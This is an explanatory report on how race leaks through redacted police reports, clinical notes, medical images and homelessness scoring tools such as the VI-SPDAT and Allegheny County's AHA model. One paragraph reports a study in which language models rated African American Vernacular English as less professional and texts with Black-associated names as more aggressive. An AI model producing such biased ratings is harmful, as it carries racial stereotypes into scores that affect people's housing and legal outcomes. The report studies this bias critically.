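California's redacted police reports offer a test of how much text still reveals about race after the obvious clues are removed. Under a 2022 law, the state's prosecutors must make a first charging decision from a police report without explicit mentions of race, people's names or descriptions of skin colour. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested bc2, the software they built to redact these reports, which 29 of the state's 58 counties reported using. The software also removes locations, hair colour, hairstyle and eye colour, which the law does not require.

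The researchers used 1,445 reports from 36 states, each with a single arrested person whose race the police had recorded. Paying experienced lawyers to read every report and guess the person's race would have cost too much, so the researchers used a language model, Grok 4.3. It checked each report for many possible clues, such as names, neighbourhood, accent, clothing or vehicles, and scored each clue it found from 0 to 100 for how strongly it suggested that the person was not white, with 50 as neutral. The researchers then combined these scores into a guess about the person's race in each report, using a simple statistical model (a logistic regression) fitted to the other reports.

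To simulate redaction, the researchers removed the scores for any information that redaction would have hidden. They calculated the AUC within each county and averaged the results, because a prosecutor already knows which county a case comes from.

| Information available | Within-county AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | 0.821 | 0.722–0.866 |
| After the redactions the law requires | 0.702 | 0.659–0.726 |
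| After bc2's additional redactions | 0.627 | 0.579–0.664 |
| County demographics, alleged offence and basic structure of the report | 0.529 | 0.501–0.587 |

Given one white and one non-white arrestee from the same county, the guesser could therefore tell which was which 70 per cent of the time after the legally required redactions. The last row is a floor for the AUC, since a prosecutor must know the alleged offence. The required redactions left the AUC 0.173 above that floor (0.702 − 0.529), and the additional ones cut this gap by 0.075 (0.702 − 0.627). Walia and colleagues report that cut as 43.1 per cent, while the table's rounded figures give 43.4. Calculated the same way, the required redactions alone close about 41 per cent of the gap between a full report and the floor, and bc2's full set closes about two-thirds.

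These percentages are rough, because the confidence intervals are wide and the middle two overlap slightly. They also assume flawless redaction, but in a separate sample bc2 missed at least one legally required redaction in 3.3 per cent of reports, so more may survive in practice. However, the test may overstate what survives, because a person's name, if the language model saw it, might have influenced its score for the person's clothing. No one knows whether prosecutors guess better or worse than the language model. Some of the remaining clues should probably stay anyway. Walia and colleagues give the example of a victim's words in African-American Vernacular English, which a prosecutor may need to read as spoken.

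Cheng and colleagues found that other features add little information about race once a name and address are known, while Walia and colleagues found that a fair amount remains after names and locations are removed. These findings can both be true if many parts of a record carry the same information about race.

### Clues that experts miss

People are poor judges of whether a record reveals race. In *Write It Like You See It* (2022), Adam, Yang and colleagues removed racial terms from nurses' notes at one hospital in Boston and one in New York, then trained models to tell Black patients from white patients. The best models had AUCs of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. When 42 doctors read a selection of the Boston notes, they were right 54 per cent of the time and usually described their answers as complete guesses.

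Some of the words that revealed patients' race were medically unsurprising, such as "sickle" and "asthma" for Black patients. Others may reflect worse care. "Bruising", "pale" and "reddened" suggested that a patient was white, perhaps because nurses overlook these signs on darker skin. Deleting the 25 most revealing words for each race lowered the Boston AUC only to 0.73.

Medical images can reveal even more about a patient's race. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) reports AUCs for predicting race of 0.91 to 0.99 from X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 from chest CT scans and 0.81 from mammograms. The researchers could not find the source of the signal. Age, sex, disease and body build together gave an AUC of no more than 0.65, and in most cases one-ninth of a chest X-ray worked almost as well as the whole. However, *Confounders mediate AI prediction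 of demographics in medical imaging* (Duffy, Clarke and colleagues, 2022) reports that models predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound, but not race. The models' limited success with race seemed to come from characteristics that happened to differ between the racial groups in the data.

A reading that looks purely physiological can carry information about race because of the device that took it. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs*, matched 844 Black intensive care patients with 844 white ones by age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. Models using four vital signs distinguished the groups with an AUC of 0.74. Models using oxygen levels from a pulse oximeter reached 0.72, but those using oxygen levels measured through a line in an artery reached only 0.60. Pulse oximeters shine light through the skin, so skin colour affects their readings.

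### Predictability and disparity

None of these figures measures a racial disparity. Gichoya and colleagues write that the ability to predict race "is itself not the issue of importance", and that the danger is in how a model might use it. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) add that it is unclear how to tell whether a model uses the information about race it contains.

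*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) makes the stronger claim that encoding race and other attributes leads to unfair performance. This is hard to prove. The researchers froze the inner layers of models that detect disease and trained a new final layer to predict race from their output. Accurate predictions show that the inner layers encode information about race, but the original final layer, which makes the diagnosis, may give that information little or no weight.

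Such clues can change how language models rate a text. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) had 19 models rate texts that differed only in their racial cues. All 19 rated the same sentence as less professional in African American Vernacular English than in standard American English, and 18 rated texts with names associated with Black people as more aggressive. If an agency uses a language model to turn case notes into features, these differences could enter a risk score even if race is not an input.

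Adam and colleagues used a simulation to separate the predictability of race from the size of the disparity. They took real notes for equal numbers of Black and white patients and invented a treatment that half of the patients needed. They then made the treatment decisions favour white patients and trained a model to copy those decisions from notes without racial terms. When treatment rates differed by 10 percentage points, the model recommended treatment for Black patients 3 points less often than for white patients. When the rates differed by 30 points, the model's gap was nearly 10 points. Race was equally predictable from the notes in both cases, and the disparity roughly tripled because the bias in the decisions the model copied had tripled.

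A linear model can absorb the missing effect of race only to the extent that its features predict race. That limit doesn't apply to the gap in average scores created by a feature that really predicts the outcome. As in the eviction example, that gap is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between the shares of each group that have the feature.

If two groups are the same size, and 55 per cent of group A and 45 per cent of group B have a feature, guessing race from that feature would be right only 55 per cent of the time. If the feature has a weight of 0.50 in a risk score, the groups' average scores differ by 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

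Another feature might be present in 95 per cent of group A and 5 per cent of group B. Guessing a person's group from this feature would be right 95 per cent of the time, but the feature adds nothing to the gap if its weight is zero. With a weight of 0.01, it would add 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009, less than a fifth of the gap that the weak proxy produced.

An eligibility criterion works like a feature with an overwhelming weight, because nothing else in a person's file can make up for failing it. If a housing programme requires a disability that 55 per cent of group A and 45 per cent of group B have, members of group A are 22 per cent more likely to qualify, even though knowing whether someone has the disability is almost useless for guessing their race.

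## How do homelessness criteria and questionnaires come to differ by race?

People classed as chronically homeless get priority for much of the country's supportive housing. To qualify, a person must have a disability, have been homeless for long enough, have slept in places that count, and have documents that prove this history. Racial groups could differ in how often they meet any of these requirements. The VI-SPDAT questionnaire can create further differences, although it gives no points for race.

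### The definition of chronic homelessness

HUD settled the current definition in a final rule in the Federal Register (2015), and the same conditions stood in eCFR's *§ 578.3 Definitions* in July 2026. An individual must meet all three:

- The person has a disability. The statute behind the rule lists substance use disorder, serious mental illness, developmental disability, post-traumatic stress disorder, cognitive impairment from a brain injury, and chronic physical illness or disability.
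- The person lives in a place not meant for habitation (a car or a park, for example), in an emergency shelter, or in a safe haven, which is a small facility for people with severe mental illness.
- The person has lived in such places for at least 12 months without a break, or on at least four separate occasions in the past three years that add up to at least 12 months.

A family qualifies if the head of the household does.

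A break means seven or more consecutive nights somewhere else. If a person enters a jail, hospital or treatment centre directly from the street or a shelter, a stay of under 90 days does not break the spell and counts towards the 12 months.

Suppose two disabled men each sleep rough for eight months, spend two weeks indoors, and then sleep rough for another eight months. The first man spends the two weeks in jail, which doesn't count as a break, so he has been homeless continuously for more than 16 months and qualifies. The second stays with his sister, which does count as a break. He doesn't qualify because he has neither a single spell of 12 months nor four separate spells. Four spells of three months each would have qualified him, even though he would have spent less time on the street.

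HUD also requires staff to look for proof, first from third-party evidence, such as a shelter record, and then from an intake worker's observations, before accepting the person's own word. One recorded contact with a homelessness service covers a calendar month unless there is evidence of a break. A person's own statement can normally cover no more than three of the 12 months, though providers may relax this limit for up to a quarter of the chronically homeless people they serve each year.

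Acceptable proof of disability includes a written statement from a licensed professional, verification from the Social Security Administration, or a disability cheque. An intake worker's observation is enough at first, but other evidence must confirm it within 45 days. Providers have a financial incentive to be strict. HUD says poor eligibility records are the most common reason its grant recipients have to repay money.

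### Who meets the criteria

Black people made up 32.7 per cent of homeless people in January 2025 and 13.5 per cent of the population, according to USAFacts' *How many homeless people are in the US?*. Poverty accounts for only part of the difference. For the 2024 count, *The 2024 Annual Homelessness Assessment Report (AHAR) to Congress* (de Sousa and Henry, 2024) reports that Black people were 21 per cent of people in poverty and 32 per cent of homeless people.

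These figures show who becomes homeless, but to see whom a criterion favours, we need to compare the homeless people who meet it with those who don't. HUD's annual count breaks down chronically homeless people and veterans by race, but HUD does not expect local bodies to document anyone's chronic status on the night of the count, so the test is looser than a housing programme's would be. Answers to the VI-SPDAT are also unverified, but they do separate disability from time spent homeless.

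In *Coordinated Entry Systems Racial Equity Analysis of Assessment Data*, a study for the consultancy C4 Innovations, Wilkey, Donegan and colleagues (2019) compared the answers of white people and people of colour in the areas around Portland (Oregon), Seattle and Roanoke (Virginia). People of colour had 1.10 times the odds of white people of reporting a year of continuous homelessness or at least four episodes, a difference that was not statistically significant. They had much lower odds than white people of reporting mental health problems (0.67 times) and substance use (0.62 times). Their odds of reporting physical health problems were 0.77 times those of white people, a difference just short of statistical significance.

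Taken at face value, the disability condition favours white people in these three places and the time condition favours neither group. The time finding is weak because its confidence interval, 0.63 to 1.91, allows a large gap in either direction. The intervals also look unreliable. The one for legal problems, 0.81 to 0.82, is far too narrow for a sample of 8,504 people. The researchers adjusted for differences between sites, but three sites are very few for that kind of adjustment.

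The pattern was more one-sided in Los Angeles. The Markup's *How We Investigated L.A.’s Homelessness Scoring System* (2023) analysed 139,931 questionnaires and found that on every component, including those about history of homelessness, Black adults were less likely than white adults to get the point. The gap was 11 percentage points for substance use (24 against 35 per cent), 8 for physical health and 7 for mental health. So the time condition may well favour white people in Los Angeles even if it doesn't in Seattle.

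Homeless veterans have a large advantage in getting housing. By De Sousa and Henry's figures, about 33,000 veterans were homeless in 2024, roughly 4 per cent of all homeless people. But in the 16 communities covered by Petry, Hill and colleagues' *Associations Between the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool and Returns to Homelessness* (2021), two programmes for veterans accounted for 2,245 of the roughly 13,300 people who left the streets for housing, or about 17 per cent. Part of the difference comes from the sample, which included only adults aged 25 and over who had been living outside shelters. Petry and colleagues also cite a 2019 study of San Diego County, in which veterans established their eligibility for housing faster and more often than other people, whatever their score.

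An advantage of that size could shift the racial make-up of the people housed, in a direction that depends on the racial make-up of local veterans.

### Suggested reasons for the differences

Black applicants may be more likely to have a relative like the sister in the example above. Wilkey and colleagues cite research from 2001 suggesting that Black Americans have more relatives in their social networks and more contact with them. If they also spend more weeks on relatives' sofas, they will lose time towards chronic status more often. But neither the C4 nor the Los Angeles analysis counted such stays, so it is conjecture that Black applicants lose more time this way.

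The VI-SPDAT could not easily supply the missing count, because it gives the same point to anyone who usually sleeps anywhere other than a shelter, transitional housing or a safe haven. People of colour in the three C4 communities had 1.25 times the odds of getting this point. The point does not show whether they were sleeping in a doorway, which counts towards chronic status, or on a cousin's sofa, which does not.

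Jail is a weaker explanation than it seems, because only a stay of 90 days or more interrupts a spell of homelessness. Shorter stays count towards the spell, so someone jailed repeatedly for a few nights at a time keeps the status. Jail could produce a racial gap only if Black homeless people served more of the long stays. That is plausible given wider patterns of imprisonment, but these studies did not measure it. People of colour in the C4 data were less likely to report legal problems, but people have good reason to hide them.

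There is somewhat more evidence that access to diagnosis plays a role. Proof of disability usually comes from a doctor or a benefits office, and the Black patients in the hospital study described earlier had fewer outpatient visits than white patients although they were sicker. Homeless people often lack the insurance and primary care doctor that those patients had, so the racial gap among them could be larger or smaller. Finding out would require comparing medical examinations with eligibility files.

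Nobody has shown that missing paperwork affects one race more than another, though many people warned HUD that it would be a problem in general. They said that people who sleep outside and avoid services leave few records, and that rural areas have few shelters to keep any. Paperwork can also matter after someone is found eligible. The Markup's *L.A. Is Changing How It Scores Vulnerability of Unhoused People* (2024) reports that Los Angeles has begun to favour applicants who already have what they need to move in, such as an identity card and a Social Security number.

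Discharge status is a more speculative explanation than military service for racial differences in eligibility for veterans' housing. HUD's annual report counts anyone who served on active duty as a veteran, regardless of how they left. A dishonourable discharge could still exclude someone from a programme that has its own discharge rule. This would produce a racial gap if the armed forces discharged Black and white members on different terms, but none of these studies recorded discharge status.

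### How the VI-SPDAT works

OrgCode Consulting and Community Solutions released the VI-SPDAT in 2013. They made it by combining a longer needs assessment with an index of the risk of early death, which came from research on homeless patients in Boston. More than a quarter of the country's roughly 400 Continuums of Care reported using it, and Petry and colleagues think the true share was higher because reporting was voluntary.

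The version for single adults has 34 questions, most of them yes-or-no, in four sections: history of housing and homelessness, risks, daily functioning, and wellness. Interviewers group the answers into 16 components worth one point each. A further point for being 60 or over brings the maximum to 17. The developers set three bands:

| Score | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | No housing programme |
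| 4–7 | Assess for rapid rehousing |
| 8 or more | Assess for permanent supportive housing |

A component can contain one to six questions, and in many components a single "yes" earns the point. For example, a person who has been attacked since becoming homeless gets one point for risk of harm, whether or not they have also attempted suicide. The emergency services component instead gives a point only if hospital visits, ambulance rides, contacts with the police and similar events add up to four or more in the past six months.

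The developers meant the questionnaire as a quick screening before a fuller assessment, but many communities seem to have based the decision on the score alone. Among the people in Petry and colleagues' data who left homelessness, 2 per cent of those who scored 7 went into supportive housing (29 of 1,225), compared with 43 per cent of those who scored 8 (644 of 1,505) and 95 per cent of those who scored 10. One answer could therefore make a great difference to the kind of housing someone got.

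### The racial gaps in scores

Wilkey and colleagues had scores for 18,793 single adults in their three communities, collected between 2014 and 2018. White people averaged 9.16 points and people of colour 8.71. Among white people, 63.4 per cent scored 8 or more, compared with 57.9 per cent of people of colour. The gap persisted when the researchers adjusted for age, gender and ethnicity. Among 6,065 families, 55.5 per cent of white families and 53.0 per cent of families of colour scored 8 or more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

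The report's best-known figure, that people of colour were "32% less likely" to get a high score, is a mistake. It comes from inverting an odds ratio of 0.76, which shows that white people's odds were about 32 per cent higher. Based on the raw percentages, people of colour were about 9 per cent less likely to reach 8 points. Petry and colleagues repeat the 32 per cent figure in their literature review.

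The category "people of colour" also combines groups with very different average scores. Black people averaged 8.39 points, 0.77 below white people, while American Indians and Alaska Natives averaged 10.83, the highest of any group. A questionnaire that simply failed to register the problems of people who are not white should not have given one of these groups the highest average.

White people were more likely to get the point on eight of the 16 components, and people of colour on three (sleeping outside a shelter, lacking meaningful daily activity, and being unable to look after basic needs). The other five showed no clear difference. The researchers also found that most components predicted a high score better for white people, and treated this as further evidence of bias. This is weaker evidence because a point adds exactly one to anyone's total, so the difference must come from which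 other points people have and how near the threshold they already are.

The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, obtained its Los Angeles data through a public records request to the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA). The data included each person's latest assessment between 2016 and October 2022. Reporters counted the adults who scored 12 or more points, which put them in the agency's top priority group. They then adjusted for the year, the part of the county, sex, veteran status and whether the person was 60 or over. The racial gaps shrank only slightly, so racial differences in military service do not explain them.

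The gap was much wider on the version for people under 25. The Markup's *L.A.’s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing* reports that 67 per cent of young white people reached the top group in 2021, compared with 46 per cent of young Black people. The shares on the mental health component were 45 and 30 per cent over the whole period.

A study in Charlotte, North Carolina, comes closest to separating the questionnaire from the eligibility criterion, because everyone in it was already on a list of chronically homeless people. *Homelessness, Racial Equity, and the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT)* (Priester, Lane and colleagues, 2021) uses scores for 1,563 people on the list. Although they all met the same criterion, White people averaged 10.0 points and people of colour 8.9, a larger gap than in the C4 study.

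| Study | High score means | White | Other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilkey and colleagues, three communities | 8 or more | 63% | People of colour 58% |
| The Markup, Los Angeles adults | 12 or more | 32% | Black 26%, Latino 28% |
| The Markup, Los Angeles under-25 version, 2021 | Top priority group | 67% | Black 46%, Latino 56% |
| Priester and colleagues, Charlotte | 10 or more | 60% | People of colour 45% |

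Courtney Cronley's 2020 study looked at race and gender together. According to Petry and colleagues' summary, women who attributed their homelessness to trauma or abuse scored higher, as the developers would have wanted. Black and white women had similarly raised odds of such experiences, but white women still had higher scores. Comparing all Black people with all white people, or all women with all men, might not show this difference.

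Racial gaps in scores do not always lead to racial gaps in housing, though they seem to have done so in Charlotte. Supportive housing there went to 58 per cent of white people and 49 per cent of people of colour. Based on the underlying numbers, these percentages appear to cover only people who found housing, not everyone on the list. In Los Angeles, LAHSA said that the questionnaire's racial effects did not show up in placements. A 2018 report by the agency found that Black people were slightly over-represented in its permanent housing programmes compared with their share of the homeless population.

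The Markup could not check LAHSA's claim because the data mixed people the agency had placed with people who had found a home themselves. People with higher scores were more likely to have a match. Of the adults who scored 17, over 33 per cent had a match and were waiting to move in, compared with under 9 per cent of those who scored 11. But staff also choose tenants to fit a building's rules, and case managers can argue for someone whose score seems too low. Either practice could offset a racial gap in scores or add to it.

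### Disclosure, questions or need

The gaps have three main explanations, which can all be true at once. Black people may tell interviewers less, the questions may capture white people's hardships better, or homeless white people may have greater needs on average.

Dennis Culhane, who studies homelessness at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Markup that Black people may be more reluctant to describe their dealings with doctors and the police, perhaps because the questions carry a stigma. The Markup also reported on Chantel Jones, a Black woman who spent most of four years in a shelter on Los Angeles's skid row and whose first score was too low for housing. She later retook the survey with a case manager she trusted more, spoke more openly about her drinking and mental health, and scored higher. About a year after that, she moved into a studio apartment.

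There is good evidence that the answers are unreliable in general. Petry and colleagues describe a study of 1,495 adults in one Midwestern area in which the same person's score often changed between assessments or interviewers. In another, of 197 chronically homeless adults in North Carolina, the answers only weakly matched established measures of trauma, health and substance use. Some errors inflate scores. A Los Angeles worker who matches people to housing told The Markup about case managers "notorious for everybody on their caseload being a 17". None of this shows that the errors differ by race, which researchers could test by comparing Black and white people's answers with their medical and jail records.

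Wilkey and colleagues criticize the questions themselves. On one question, people get a point if they are not taking medicine a doctor has prescribed, so someone who has never seen a doctor cannot get the point that way. The other way to get it is to admit misusing or selling medication, which is hard for someone who already expects to be treated badly. On another question, people get a point if they lost their housing because of a broken relationship or because of family or friends. Black people with strong family ties might score lower on this question, and the researchers question whether such ties should keep anyone from getting housing.

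These criticisms of particular questions are sensible. Wilkey and colleagues also presume that a fair tool would give equitable scores, with questions that capture each group's vulnerabilities equally. That would be right if the groups had equal needs, but whether they do is in dispute.

Homeless people of different races could have different needs because of how they become homeless. In a hypothetical example, two groups each contain 1,000 poor people, 100 of whom are seriously ill. Half of the ill people in each group become homeless. Among the others, 15 per cent of group A become homeless but only 5 per cent of group B, because landlords discriminate against group A and its members can get less financial help from family. Group A then has 185 homeless people, of whom 50 (27 per cent) are ill. Group B has 95, of whom 50 (53 per cent) are ill.

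If two groups were equally ill to begin with, but discrimination made healthier members of group A homeless, an accurate questionnaire would give homeless members of A lower scores on average. The over-representation of Black people among the homeless makes something like this possible, but it does not show how much of the score gap this process explains.

A score gap cannot settle the matter, because it combines two unknown quantities:

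gap in average scores = gap in average need + gap in average measurement error

Black people in the C4 data scored 0.77 points lower than white people. This gap would appear if their needs were 0.77 points lower and the questionnaire measured both groups equally well. It would also appear if their needs were the same and they under-reported by an extra 0.77 points, or if their needs were half a point higher and they under-reported by an extra 1.27 points. Collecting more scores would measure the gap more precisely but would not distinguish between these explanations.

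### What happened to people afterwards

Researchers can use later outcomes to check whether a score measures need equally well for Black and white people. If Black people later die or fall seriously ill more often than white people with the same score, the score understates their need. Researchers found the fault in the health care algorithm through a similar comparison. For homelessness scores, the comparison works only if researchers account for who received housing, because housing can prevent death and serious illness.

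The VI-SPDAT score contains some information about who will struggle. Petry and colleagues used data from OrgCode to follow 11,036 single adults for a year after they left the streets. About 30 per cent returned to the homelessness system. Each extra point on the VI-SPDAT was associated with 19 per cent higher odds of returning, after adjustment for race, age, gender, sexual orientation and year of assessment. Among people who scored 8, 48.8 per cent of those who went into rapid rehousing returned, compared with 15.8 per cent of those who got supportive housing, although assignment to the two programmes was not random.

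After accounting for the type of housing and many of the individual answers, the researchers found that Black and white people had the same odds of returning (odds ratio 1.00, confidence interval 0.91 to 1.10). This counts against the idea that Black people hide much more need than white people, because more of them should then have returned. The odds for Native Americans and Alaska Natives were 1.70 times those for white people. The questionnaire may miss some of their needs even though they had the highest scores in the C4 data, but there were only 117 of them.

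The Black–white result covers only people who had already found somewhere to live, so it would miss any Black people whom the questionnaire wrongly kept out of housing. Returning to the homelessness system is also an imperfect sign of need, since a person who dies, goes to prison or moves to another county does not return.

Researchers at the University of Southern California and the University of California, Los Angeles, worked with LAHSA to compare scores with later harms such as jail and death. According to The Markup, they concluded in November 2023 that the tool favoured white people and was "not much more accurate than a random guess at predicting vulnerability". Culhane had earlier compared the tool to flipping a coin.

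The two studies can both be right, because a score might predict fairly well who will lose a new home but poorly who will die without one. A housing agency needs to know the second. Poor accuracy also removes the best defence of the racial gap, which would be that Black people get lower priority on average because they are in less danger. If scores barely predict harm to individuals, they give little reason to believe that one group is in less danger than another. Jail is a doubtful measure of harm, for the same reasons as Allegheny County's labels, so the evidence on deaths should carry more weight.

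### The developers' retreat

Community Solutions, one of the VI-SPDAT's two developers, warned in 2016 against "the Robot Trap", the belief that the tool could replace human judgement about who gets housing. The other developer, OrgCode, announced in 2020 that it would phase out support for the then-current version, partly because of concerns about race.

Some communities kept using the tool. *Journalists* (2023), The Markup's guide for reporters who want to repeat its investigation elsewhere, cites the developers as saying that dozens of other cities and counties use it. Los Angeles planned to drop the tool but had no replacement, and in February 2024 LAHSA was still using it for permanent housing while working on a revised questionnaire.

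By then, the agency no longer required a score for interim housing or time-limited subsidies. For permanent housing, staff used to start with the highest scores, but now they could consider anyone with 8 or more and choose among them on other grounds. The difference between a 9 and a 15 therefore mattered less, and staff relied more on the other grounds, which include already having the right documents. Nobody has published figures on how the document requirement affects applicants of different races.

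## What happened when Allegheny County replaced its questionnaire with a race-blind model?

In August 2020, Allegheny County stopped ranking homeless people with the VI-SPDAT and switched to the Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA), a model that did not use race. The rules on disability, chronic homelessness and veteran status stayed in place, so the switch was a rough test of how much the questionnaire had contributed to the racial gap in housing. Black and white clients got similar scores from the new model, but white clients still enrolled in housing programmes more often, by about the same margin as before.

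### How the designers built the score

*Using Predictive Risk Modeling to Prioritize Services for People Experiencing Homelessness* (Centre for Social Data Analytics, 2020) describes the first version of the model. The centre, at Auckland University of Technology in New Zealand, used 5,531 assessments that the county carried out between January 2016 and March 2017. For each person, the designers created more than 370 features from county records, such as months in jail or days of mental health treatment. The demographic features covered age and gender but not race. Other features gave the poverty rate in the person's ZIP code, a possible proxy for race.

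The designers trained one model for each of the three labels: a jail stay, a mental health hospital stay, and frequent emergency room visits. They used a form of regression called the lasso, which drops features that add little to the prediction, and the jail model ended up with only 34. Each model ranks people from 1 to 20, and each rank earns points:

| Rank on one model | Points |
|---|---|
| 20 | 5 |
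| 18–19 | 4 |
| 15–17 | 3 |
| 10–14 | 2 |
| 5–9 | 1 |
| 1–4 | 0 |

A man who ranks 20 for jail, 12 for emergency visits and 6 for mental health stays gets 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 points out of 15. The designers divided people into ten equal groups by total points, which gives the final score from 1 to 10.

The developers also tried labels that they later rejected. A model that predicted future substance use treatment was the most accurate of all, with an AUC of 0.86, but people with high scores were not clearly more likely to die within a year, and treatment may protect people. Models that predicted future homelessness were less accurate (AUC 0.66 to 0.72), and the people they ranked highest were, if anything, less likely to die than others. One reason is that someone who dies early in the year can't build up a record of shelter stays.

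Deaths are a useful check because the county records them whether or not the person ever used its services. People who scored 10 on the finished AHA were 3.6 times as likely to die within a year as people with lower scores. That figure combines all races, so it doesn't show whether Black and white people with the same score were equally likely to die.

### The audit and the forecast

Before the launch, the county commissioned an audit from the consultancy Eticas. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessment of the predictive system for risk of homelessness*, Castillo, Martín Zamorano and colleagues (2020) counted single people with a score of 9 or 10 as high risk, then compared the scores with what happened to people in the following year.

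| Single people | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 9 or 10 | 23.0% | 22.9% |
| Had a mental health hospital stay | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| Had frequent emergency room visits | 22.9% | 25.9% |
| Went to jail | 21.7% | 18.7% |

Black and white people were equally likely to get a high score, apparently because the labels offset each other. The two health labels favoured white people and the jail label favoured Black people. If the designers had dropped the jail label, which depends partly on policing, Black people would probably have scored lower than white people.

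The model missed 43 per cent of the Black people who later had a mental health hospital stay, and 49 per cent of the white people who did, by scoring them 8 or below. For jail, it missed 62 per cent of Black people and 59 per cent of white people. The auditors rated the risk of racial discrimination as low, but their standards were loose. They saw little cause for concern if a group's share of high scores was within ten percentage points of its rate of harm, and they called a difference in missed cases strong only if one group's rate was double the other's. The racial gap in enrolment at the time was about 3 percentage points, so a model that produced a gap of that size could easily pass.

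The auditors found a much larger difference by disability. Among single people, 24.9 per cent of those with a disability got a high score, compared with 6.1 per cent of those without one. Disabled people went to hospital far more often, but they were only slightly more likely to go to jail (20.8 against 16.9 per cent). The model missed 90 per cent of the people without a disability who later went to jail. The difference by disability could affect racial disparities, because 91.4 per cent of white people in the data reported a disability, compared with 81.0 per cent of Black people. The auditors left examining race and disability together for a later report.

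In *DHS's Response to Eticas' Report*, Allegheny County DHS (2020) said it was comfortable with possible "overprotection" of disabled people because they were the most vulnerable group and because a person must have a disability to count as chronically homeless. The county did not discuss the racial difference in disability. In its one sentence about race, it wrote that it welcomed the lack of disparities between age groups, apparently a copying error.

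The designers had simulated how the county would fill 415 places for single people with each tool. They forecast that Black people would get 203 places under the AHA, compared with 127 under the VI-SPDAT, and that chronically homeless people would get 56 fewer places under the AHA. In a separate simulation for families, Black families would get 14 fewer places under the AHA.

The designers suspected that people had withheld information when answering the VI-SPDAT. Many had told interviewers that they had not been in jail when county records showed that they had. Early signs suggested that the false answers were not random, but the designers did not report whether these answers differed by race.

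### Similar scores, unequal enrolment

Cheng and colleagues, a different team from the one that studied family doctors' records, examined what happened after the launch, using 6,542 assessments of single adults from January 2018 to March 2022. About two-thirds of the assessments were from before the launch. The team left out families and young people, whose priority depends on additional rules, and the few people who were neither Black nor white. They also ran the AHA on the older cases, so they had both questionnaire and AHA scores for those people.

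| | Black, before | White, before | Black, after | White, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessments | 2,176 | 2,147 | 1,141 | 1,078 |
| Mean VI-SPDAT score | 7.5 | 8.4 | – | – |
| Mean AHA score | 6.5 | 6.3 | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| Service rate | 14.5% | 17.6% | 19.5% | 23.3% |

The service rate is the share of assessments that led to enrolment. The gap between white and Black clients' service rates grew from 3.1 to 3.8 percentage points after the switch, but both rates rose, so white clients' relative advantage hardly changed. They were 21 per cent more likely than Black clients to enrol before the switch and 19 per cent more likely afterwards.

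The gap in enrolment persisted after the launch, even though the new tool gave Black and white clients similar scores and the two groups had previously enrolled at similar rates when their VI-SPDAT scores were the same. Staff did take the new scores into account. Once the researchers accounted for eligibility, the AHA scores they calculated for the earlier period had no clear relationship with enrolment. After the launch, each extra point raised a client's odds of enrolling by about 35 per cent.

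The AHA may have helped Black clients at the highest risk. Before the switch, white clients with an AHA score of 9 or 10 had enrolled more often than Black clients with the same score, and afterwards this gap seemed to close. The formal test estimated an improvement for high-risk Black clients, but its margin of error included both a moderate worsening and a very large improvement. Cheng and colleagues therefore found no clear evidence that the AHA reduced the disparity, but they did not show that it had no effect.

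In their data, Black people made up about 46 per cent of the single adults who enrolled before the launch and 47 per cent afterwards. The designers' simulation had forecast a rise from 31 to 49 per cent. Its estimate was therefore roughly right for the AHA but far too low for the VI-SPDAT, even allowing for the simulation's slightly different population. The designers had combined VI-SPDAT scores with the county's new priority rules, but staff had not filled places that way before the launch.

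The pandemic makes any before-and-after comparison difficult. The AHA launched during a stay-at-home order that lasted in the county from 23 March to 24 September 2020. The county had already changed its programmes to reduce the number of homeless people, and enrolment was rising for both racial groups. The share of clients who were chronically homeless also rose by 9 or 10 percentage points in each group. The racial gap narrowed briefly after the launch and then widened again, but these changes were small enough to be due to chance.

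The researchers also had ties to the AHA. Rhema Vaithianathan led its development, Alexandra Chouldechova gave feedback on its methods, and Cameron Drayton had been a part-time intern at the county. The county could comment on the paper but could not block it. The researchers might have been inclined to present the AHA favourably, but their main finding was unfavourable. Their explanation needs more scrutiny, because it attributes that finding largely to factors outside the AHA.

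### Do the eligibility criteria explain the gap?

Cheng and colleagues attribute the persistent gap partly to eligibility. White clients were more likely to be chronically homeless or to have a disability, while Black clients were more likely to be veterans.

| Criterion | Black, before | White, before | Black, after | White, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic homelessness | 25.2% | 29.8% | 35.4% | 38.6% |
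| Disability | 91.2% | 95.2% | 91.0% | 93.9% |
| Veteran status | 9.1% | 7.8% | 7.8% | 6.4% |

These differences could affect enrolment through the AHA score, for example because disabled people have more hospital records. In an appendix, the researchers estimated how much higher or lower the score was for people who met each criterion, holding the others constant. Chronic homelessness went with 0.64 more points, disability with 1.86 more and veteran status with 0.58 fewer. Multiplying each figure by the racial difference after the launch gives white clients' advantage:

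- chronic homelessness: 0.64 × (0.386 − 0.354) = 0.020
- disability: 1.86 × (0.939 − 0.910) = 0.054
- veteran status: −0.58 × (0.064 − 0.078) = 0.008

The total is about 0.08 points on a ten-point scale. Black clients still had a higher average score than white clients (7.1 versus 6.6), so the criteria cannot have put white clients ahead through the score.

Disability, chronic homelessness and veteran status have much more influence outside the model than in it. Supportive housing requires a disability, and the county uses chronic homelessness and veteran status to break ties between people with the same score. Ties are common because there are only ten scores. The designers planned for about 2,240 assessments of single people a year and expected 101 places in supportive housing for them. If the scores were evenly spread, roughly 220 assessments would get the top score. There would then be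 more top scorers than places, so the tie-breaks could decide who got one.

The researchers' statistics support this. A model of enrolment that used the AHA score, the period and race had a pseudo-R² of 0.03, where 0 means the model explains nothing. Adding demographics and eligibility criteria raised it to 0.28. The criteria therefore seem to strongly affect whether an individual is enrolled, but they can explain a racial gap only to the extent that the groups meet them at different rates.

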